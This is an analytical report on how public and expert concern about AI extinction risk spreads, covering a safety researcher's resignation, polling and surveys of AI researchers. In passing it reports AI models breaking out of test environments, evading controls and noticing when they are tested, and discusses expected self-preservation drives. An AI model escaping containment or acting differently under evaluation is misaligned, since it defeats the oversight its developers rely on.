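The audience had changed too. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support ways to deliberately pace AI development. In Watts and Dodds' simulations, the size of a cascade depended more on how many people were ready to be persuaded than on who went first. Coxon's case fits that finding, but it also fits paddo's explanation.

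Some of the early spread was planned. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Journalists often agree to hold a story until a set time, so the timing is evidence of preparation but not of misconduct.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, called the episode a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already thought because enough others have made it safe. In an information cascade, by contrast, people copy what others have chosen. The distinction affects how strong the replies were as evidence. Hubinger had worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic, and Christiano had been writing about loss of control for years. Coxon didn't persuade either of them. The public learned from their replies what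 they believed, which was valuable, but the replies didn't add new investigations of the danger.

### What the lost shares could prove

The day after he resigned, Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Employees had to stay six months to keep any, and he had stayed four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

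A warning is more believable when the speaker gives up something to make it that a liar would be unwilling to give up. Suppose a reader initially thinks a man in Coxon's position is equally likely to be sincere or to be promoting his employer. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 30% of sincere people would give up their shares to speak, but only 5% of promoters would. Learning that he gave up his shares moves the odds that he is sincere from 1:1 to 6:1, or from 50% to about 86%.

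The calculation doesn't support the claim about AI itself. Someone who sincerely believed a mistaken argument would have given up the shares just as readily. A reader who already thought Coxon was honest should therefore have learned almost nothing about the danger from his sacrifice.

There were also reasons to discount the sacrifice a little. The evidence for it is Coxon's own account, and reports disagree about how long he was at Anthropic. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) cites a report that he was there for about six weeks, and paddo cites another that he joined in July. If either is right, his shares were more than two months from vesting. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, whose value could rise if the public came to see AI as immensely powerful, though he had just accused OpenAI of recklessness. Public attention is also useful to someone who wants to work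 in advocacy.

His posts contained several claims, and outsiders could check some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Public evidence | What outsiders could not check |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI think it could kill everyone | Hubinger and Marks agreed under their own names | How many of their colleagues think so |
| Executives are more afraid than they admit | Marks said that senior staff were more concerned | What executives said in private |
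| Competition will make companies careless | The companies were plainly racing | Whether they would cut corners in future. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety |
| AI could in fact cause extinction | The break-outs that summer showed that models could evade some controls | Whether more capable models would seek control and succeed |

By the end of the week, the first claim was well supported, but the last was about as uncertain as before. VandeHei and Allen had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and thought it would be reckless to ignore them, partly because these insiders could see models that the public couldn't. Even so, the reporters called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Like the minister with her physicist, an ordinary reader had to rely on experts whose claims she couldn't check, but she had never met them, and they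 had signed contracts to keep their employers' secrets.

Hubinger's 10% has the same limitation. It is a personal estimate of the chance of an event that has never happened, so no one could calculate it from past cases. It mainly showed people that a well-informed person took the possibility seriously.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Constantin reports that a senior Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". The Pentagon wanted advanced AI for its own purposes, and earlier that year it had fought publicly with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. The official therefore had reasons to dislike the warning whether or not it was true. Critics of the AI companies similarly say that the warning's supporters had their own reasons to welcome it.

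The more common objection was that warnings of extinction help sell AI. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that they also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Tenbarge describes a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. Critics also suspect the large companies of inviting regulation that they could afford and smaller rivals could not.

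The evidence is against the charge that the people warning about advanced AI don't believe what they say. The warnings are older than the companies, and Bengio and Russell are academics. It would also be strange marketing for the head of a company's safety research to announce that the company had no plan for the most dangerous version of its product. Anthropic's official response to Coxon, as paddo quotes it, offered ordinary corporate reassurance instead of a warning, saying that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry.

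A better version of the charge doesn't require anyone to lie. A company can employ people who are truly frightened and still benefit when the public concludes that its product must be astonishing. Journalists, investors and executives may then repeat the frightening claims more often than the dull ones. Coxon's lost shares don't rebut this version, because it concerns who repeats the warnings and why. Anthropic also had more reason than usual that September to care what investors thought of its technology because, as the Associated Press noted, it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors could have taken the warnings as a sign that the technology was powerful, or as a reason to stay away.

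If AI companies do gain from fear, readers should give less weight to how often they hear the warnings, and to warnings from people whose pay depends on a company's value. They can give as much weight as before to a technical result that an outsider has reproduced.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is trying to build human-level AI, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that the public took Coxon for a programmer who became alarmed by his work, but that Coxon already belonged to a movement worried about AI before he trained a large model. Goertzel's evidence includes a scholarship that Coxon reportedly received in 2022 from the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also funds Open Philanthropy.

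Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear was heartfelt. A scholarship doesn't show what someone believed, and a person can arrive worried and become more so. Coxon told Mills that his breaking point was the pressure to win, combined with models getting harder to monitor, and that models now routinely noticed when researchers were testing them. But if Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon is weaker evidence than he first appeared. Someone who was already worried when he took the job, and stayed worried, tells the public less about the work than a neutral engineer who became frightened by doing it.

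### Choosing the messenger

As far as the public record shows, nobody appointed Coxon as a spokesman, but organisations have deliberately recruited other messengers. CAIS, the centre that published the one-sentence statement of 2023, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement to reach people who don't follow AI research. Its plans included emotional video advertisements, podcasts and "strategic influencer collaborations". The Frame Fellowship supports content creators who want to make videos and other material about AI safety.

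Creators endorse the argument and also have to explain it in a form their followers will watch. A follower may have spent hundreds of hours with a creator and may trust her more than any professor. She probably earned that trust with jokes, games or science lessons, so this is another case of reputation transfer. A fellowship could help her explain the argument better by giving her time to study the subject and experts to question, but it could also give her an incentive to stay worried. Viewers can weigh these possibilities only if she tells them who funded the fellowship.

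Opponents of strict regulation pay for publicity too. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter rules. Voters who see advertisements from both sides learn little from them except that both are well funded.

The Future of Life Institute used unlikely allies to similar effect in October 2025. It published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could do it safely, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but newspapers paid at least as much attention to the other signatories. They included Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Apple's co-founder Steve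 Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Pope on AI. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

The duke's signature helped the statement reach people who would never read one by computer scientists, but it isn't evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligent machine. Bannon's may have mattered more, because it made it harder for Republicans to treat the subject as a concern of the left. The statement was also more demanding than the one from 2023, because its signers asked for a prohibition, while the earlier signers had only called reducing the risk of extinction a priority. The heads of the leading AI companies could therefore sign the 2023 statement but had obvious reasons to avoid the later one.

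The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed, and only 5% wanted it as fast as possible. Most people will agree that a dangerous-sounding thing should wait until it is safe, especially if they have never considered the downsides of waiting. The result shows that the demand didn't sound extreme to the public, but not that 64% of Americans had been worrying about superintelligence.

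### What the polls measured

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of American liberals who were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

Two other pollsters have repeated milder questions. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. It interviewed 10,260 adults in November 2021 and 5,023 in June 2025. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more good or harm in people's own day-to-day lives. It interviewed roughly 1,500 adults each time.

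| Pollster | What it counted | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | November 2021: Democrats 31%, Republicans 45% | June 2025: Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% |
| Quinnipiac | Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | April 2025: 44% of adults | March 2026: 55% of adults |

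The figures in different rows can't be compared. A woman who expects AI to take her job will tell Quinnipiac that it will do her more harm than good, but she may still find the idea of extinction absurd. People can also tell YouGov they are concerned about something they consider very unlikely, as many people worry about plane crashes. None of these questions measures how likely the public thinks extinction is.

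The 19-point rise among liberals is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each YouGov poll had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the change would have been about 8 percentage points. The one-point drop among conservatives is too small to be meaningful.

Coxon can't have caused the changes that Pew and Quinnipiac found, because both finished their interviews months before he resigned. YouGov's comparison covers three years, so it can't isolate the effect of one week in September. To measure that, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before 8 September and again soon afterwards.

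Progress in AI can't fully explain why liberals became more worried while conservatives didn't, since both groups lived through it. The release of ChatGPT doesn't explain this difference either, because it came in November 2022, before YouGov's first reading. It may well explain a jump in Pew's national figures, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following August.

People often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support, whose signals political scientists call party cues. This explanation fits the timing of the three-year trend. The heads of several large technology companies stood near Trump at his inauguration in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". These events gave liberals who distrusted Trump new reasons to distrust AI. Conservative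 media also provided cues. Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, called AI doomerism a psychological operation on 15 September, a day after Trump called the fear of extinction a "hoax", but those two remarks came far too late to explain much of the trend.

But only some Republican cues were dismissive. Bannon had signed the 2025 statement, and Cruz was frightened by Coxon's posts. These mixed signals could explain why conservative concern stayed level instead of falling.

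Trust in scientists is another possible explanation. In a Pew survey from late 2024, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. The same warning from Hinton and Bengio would then have persuaded more liberals than conservatives, even if no politician had commented on it. People who disliked Trump or the technology companies may also have started calling themselves liberal, which would have changed the makeup of the groups. Interviewing the same people every year would test this. Separating party cues from trust in scientists would take an experiment in which different people hear the same warning from different messengers.

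### How the movement lost trust

A bad reputation can also spread from one person to others who rely on being trusted. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that included many funders of AI safety. He ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and said he had become rich to give the money away. His Future Fund committed more than $100 million that year to AI safety and other causes, and FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic.

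In November 2022 FTX's customers tried to withdraw their money and found that about $8 billion was missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Researchers who had counted on the fund's grants lost them, and some who had already spent the money worried that FTX's creditors would ask for it back.

The fraud at Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange is some evidence about the judgement of the people who had vouched for him, though not about whether AI is dangerous. That evidence is stronger because reporters later found that several of the movement's leaders had heard complaints about his conduct in 2018. Anyone who trusted those leaders to assess a strange argument about the future could reasonably take into account that they had misjudged a man they knew.

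The collapse seems to have done the most damage among people close to the movement. Rethink Priorities, a research group with its own ties to effective altruism, surveyed members and found that their satisfaction with the community had fallen afterward. The wider public had little trust to lose, since fewer than 7% of American adults had heard of effective altruism in the spring of 2022, by the same group's estimate.

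Effective altruism's reputation suffered again a year later. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement, and many commentators concluded that believers in AI doom had tried to wreck a successful company. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

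A law firm that reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the directors, who had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. By then, people had been saying for months that the board fired him over safety concerns. The board had said so little at the time that people were left to guess at its motive, and the directors' connections made this explanation easy to believe.

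In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, told *Wired* that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism", although Tallinn and Moskovitz had been among the company's early investors. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving the same year, for separate reasons. When people drop a label but keep their colleagues and funders, the public has a harder time telling which warnings come from the same circle.

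Timnit Gebru had objected to that circle before either scandal was over. She had led AI ethics research at Google until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the harms of large language models. In a November 2022 essay for *Wired*, she pointed out that wealthy men including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried had paid for work on AI safety, and that some of them had also funded the companies racing to build the technology. In her view, they had used their money to decide which dangers mattered, so that work on hypothetical extinction received large grants while underpaid data workers and people harmed by biased systems received much less attention.

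Her factual point about the funders is largely right, since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant and Tallinn invested in Anthropic. The funders' usual defence is that careful people should have influence inside companies that will exist anyway. Coxon heard a version of that defence at Anthropic. He says in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) that the company believed it was the only responsible developer and was therefore racing to get there first.

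Gebru and Coxon agree that this reasoning serves the companies well, but Gebru thinks talk of superintelligence distracts people from what the companies are already doing, while Coxon thinks they may actually build it. In 2021 Gebru founded her own institute, with money from charitable foundations, so that researchers could study AI without depending on the technology industry. Her readers still have to decide whether those foundations are a more trustworthy source of money than Tallinn.

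## What do surveys show about AI researchers' concern and its sources?

Evan Hubinger works on AI safety, so his estimate of the danger is a poor guide to what most AI researchers think. Since 2016, several teams have asked large numbers of people who publish AI research how worried they are. The answers are fairly informative about how much concern there is, but much less so about where it came from.

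### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, the group that compiled the list of ten arguments for the risk. It wrote to people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
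| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of the same outcome because people cannot control AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% |

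The median answer was 5%, but respondents disagreed a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mean answer to the general extinction question in 2023 was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. Hubinger's figure would not stand out among theirs, although his covers only one decade. Still, 68% of respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one.

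ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came out between the 2022 survey, which closed that August, and the next one, which opened in October 2023. Researchers brought their forecast for human-level AI forward by 13 years. But their answers on extinction hardly changed, and the share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, researchers in general apparently did not become more worried about the danger when they came to expect human-level AI sooner.

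The wider sample probably doesn't explain this, since Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new venues, as they report in the 2025 journal version of the same paper. But AI Impacts didn't track individuals over time, so some people may have become more worried while others became less so.

Support among AI researchers for giving safety research a higher priority rose mostly before ChatGPT. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted society to do this. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found 68% in a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, and AI Impacts found 70% in 2023. Part of the rise may be due to wording, because Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly enough to include making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", which few engineers would oppose.

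### What a 5% answer is worth

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers different wordings of the extinction question. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than that of extinction from AI in general. Yet in 2023, researchers asked the narrower question gave a mean estimate of 19.4%, while those asked the general one gave 16.2%. The groups were large enough that random variation is an unlikely explanation. Describing a specific way extinction could happen probably made it easier to imagine.

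Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected by how a question is asked, but their 5% is still better read as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" than as a measurement.

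Low response rates could also skew the results if worried people were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, AI Impacts paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

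The best reason to doubt that the result came from worried researchers being more likely to respond is the answers of those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. The subject had come up in their conversations a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction, yet their median estimate was also 5%.

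This is a good reply to the charge of bias. But someone who can barely remember thinking about a question hasn't worked through the premises, so their 5% is either a quick guess or a number they picked up from other people. Similar answers from a few thousand researchers may therefore reflect far fewer considered opinions, and AI Impacts didn't ask enough about the answers to tell how many.

### Newer surveys and panels

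AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it was still promising to publish the results. The best published figure for what AI researchers at large think about extinction risk therefore dates from 2023, which is old for this field. More recent surveys have used different questions or respondents.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their answers suggest they are not. According to Tech Brew (2025), the team thought that the range of opinion in the field was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people contacted replied, and that the team apparently threw out a fifth of the completed surveys.

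The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% when asked for a number and still worry mostly about deepfakes. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a large study from late 2025, reported much more alarming numbers. The 272 experts judged 24 risks and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. But the threshold for a catastrophe was something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of extinction. The study also used the Delphi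 method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. That can correct careless mistakes, but it moves people from their independent impressions towards all-things-considered views.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys the same experts repeatedly, so it could eventually show whether individuals change their minds. Participants take the surveys seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The first three rounds covered progress in AI, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers said they would add some questions about risk in later rounds.

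In the newest result, from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace while 38% chose a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the questions differ enough that their wording could explain some of the gap.

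Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, answering a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey before the event began, gave a median of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The main reason is probably that people who choose to attend such an event are already worried, though the wording had also changed slightly and AI had advanced for two more years.

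### Field's two camps

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to answer that question with a survey. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship where Field was doing the study. About 10% replied, for a total of 111 responses. Of those who gave an occupation, roughly two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% on AI safety.

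Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, and the answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Karnofsky's 2012 objection, that AI could run as a tool, still seems central to the disagreement.

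| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average, 1 to 5) | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
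| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The camps overlap more than their names suggest. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, and holding both is probably common. The column for safety researchers also needs care because it almost certainly describes only seven people. Their averages on all nine statements are exact sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example).

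Field also asked how well the experts knew some AI safety terms. "Instrumental convergence" refers to Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid being switched off. The survey found that 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, but the results section gives that figure as the share who knew it well or fairly well. The results section must be right, because 37% knew at least a little about the term, so more than 21% had heard of it.

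Together, the 77% and 63% figures imply that at least 40% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe while knowing, at most, the name of a central argument for it. Some of them may have been deferring to people like Hinton. Others may know the idea but not the term, since half the sample expected self-preservation drives to emerge. Others may have had another kind of catastrophe in mind. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

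### Does unfamiliarity make researchers sceptical?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The survey answers give this some support. Among respondents who were very familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

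The same figures would appear if the influence ran the other way. People who become worried about AI have a reason to read about it and so learn the terms, while people who think the worry is silly don't read about it. The fellowship adds to the problem because most of the safety researchers in the sample came through it, and people who join an AI safety fellowship are already worried and well read before they take the survey.

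About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and four of them (15%) thought we can always turn an AI off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed with that, since their average was too low. If all seven were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the share to roughly 21%. Most of the gap would remain, but it would be based on the answers of 19 people.

Field's most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. A sceptic could therefore reverse Field's reasoning and infer that concern comes from not knowing how AI systems work, but neither inference is safe. AI Impacts' results don't settle the question either. The researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, so unfamiliarity doesn't lead people to answer zero, but those who had thought about it more tended to give higher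 estimates.

Field did run an experiment that could help. Software randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, and participants rated the nine statements before and after:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketches a dramatic near future
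- a *Wired* news story about preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline

Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose very slightly after the readings, but Field found that the shift was not statistically significant. The dramatic scenario and the news story had similar effects.

If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a clear explanation by a leading expert to reduce it. Field takes the result as a sign that the two worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per reading. With answers this spread out, a comparison between two readings could reliably detect only a difference of nearly a whole point or more on the five-point scale. Few five-minute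 readings have that large an effect, and even a whole book by Russell had not changed Bengio's work.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers also defer to what they think is the general opinion in their field, and they can badly misjudge it. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who work on language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. They asked respondents whether they agreed with each of a series of statements, and then what percentage of the field they thought would agree.

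One of the largest mistakes was about scaling, the practice of making models bigger and giving them more data. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought scaling could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Anyone who accepted this view because they thought most researchers held it was therefore mistaken about the field. Enthusiasts for large models were publishing the most talked-about results at the time, so people may have assumed that the most prominent opinion was also the most common.

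Improve the News' *Survey* reports that 36% of the researchers in the same survey feared that AI could cause a catastrophe on the level of a nuclear war. This was six months before ChatGPT, when AI researchers seldom discussed such fears in public. That silence made it easy for them to misjudge one another's fears too, though their error about scaling doesn't prove that they did. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. A researcher who expects that reaction from colleagues has a reason not to mention their own 5% estimate of the risk, and their silence then helps convince others that nobody in the field is worried. Karnofsky read too much into this kind of silence for years.

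### Which writers researchers find convincing

Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in early 2022, presented the standard arguments for existential risk, and asked what they thought of them. Field later based the nine statements on 42 of the transcripts. In a follow-up, Gates and the computer scientist Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each of eight introductions to AI safety.

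Field reports that the researchers preferred more technical, less philosophical material written for a machine-learning audience, usually by machine-learning researchers. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley. Russell's essay, which later did best in Field's experiment, came in the middle. The two least popular pieces were by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy and whose writing had influenced many people already concerned about AI.

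Researchers may be more inclined to trust other researchers, but Steinhardt also wrote differently from Carlsmith, starting from the behaviour of real systems rather than from what an ideally capable agent would want. Gates and Burns couldn't separate the effect of the writer's reputation from that of the style of argument, because the two varied together. With 28 raters, the exact order is also uncertain.

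In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents had the most confidence in scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, moderate confidence in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook or the military. These answers don't show whose warnings about extinction the respondents believed, because a person can trust an association to manage AI well without believing what its president says about extinction.

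### What nobody has asked

None of these teams asked researchers who first raised the concern with them, or whether they would still hold it if that person hadn't. One survey asked forum users whom they defer to, but it didn't sample AI researchers in general. So we can't infer from the number of worried researchers how many assessed the risk independently. Nobody has asked unworried researchers, either, whether they got their confidence from LeCun or from Ng's joke about Mars.

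AI Impacts could easily ask researchers about the sources of their concern. It could request two estimates instead of one, as Hinton gave, with one based on the respondent's independent impression and the other on everything they know, including other people's views. It could then ask respondents to name the people who most influenced the second estimate. Respondents would get some of this wrong, as Karnofsky may have done about his friends.

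An experiment would rely less on memory. Field varied both the author and the text, so a stronger response to Russell could have come from his argument or his reputation. A better design would give every participant the same passage by Russell, with his name on only half the copies.

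## Did reputation, argument or progress in AI change minds?

People may start to worry about advanced AI because someone they trust is worried, or because they follow the arguments and find them convincing. Progress in AI could also worry both them and the people they trust. These explanations predict different things about who changes their mind and when. Researchers could test the effect of reputation by putting Russell's name on half the copies of a passage.

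| Explanation | Who should change | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | People who trust the messenger | Soon after the messenger speaks | The same message works just as well without the name |
| Argument | People who study the premises, whoever presents them | After they have had time to think | Informed people study the case for months and don't move |
| Progress | People who follow or use AI, including those who know nobody who is worried | After a striking release or incident | AI improves a great deal and opinion stays where it was |

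Suppose a professor signs a letter a month after GPT-4 comes out, because a friend has explained the premises to her. Reputation, argument and progress in AI could each explain her decision, so it helps to look for cases in which only one of the three was present.

### Four months of paid argument

Argument should be most likely to change minds when informed people have months to listen to each other and earn money for being persuasive. The Forecasting Research Institute created these conditions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts, many of them on AI, and 80 superforecasters, selected for their unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They had earned those records on questions that resolved within a year or two, on topics such as foreign elections and the price of gold.

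Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw what the other teams had predicted. Participants gave reasons throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

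Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash. The institute also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Such rewards don't work for forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, because the date is too distant to motivate anyone and nobody would be alive to collect if it happened. So participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and could earn money for coming close. The main published estimates are participants' own stated beliefs, with no money at stake.

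At the start, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

Even this modest convergence may not be real. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* who had read the full results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts left, the experts' median would have fallen even if nobody who stayed changed their mind. If the people who left were the most open to persuasion, the tournament would have understated how much argument can shift beliefs. Karger calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes of belief. He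 also distrusts the statistical significance of the convergence, because the usual test treats forecasts as independent and these forecasters had spent months talking to each other.

Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. The groups had a long record to consult for natural risks, but not for the machines they disagreed about, which nobody had built.

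In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if people look for evidence that they are right, and do so more freely when a question won't be settled soon enough for a wrong answer to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, an easy mistake to make if their friends shared the worry.

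Many of the experts did have such friends. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament was partly a contest between two communities. Some of the debate was about whom to trust. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. A superforecaster replied that this wasn't evidence, "just an opinion that you're deferring to", and the two made no progress.

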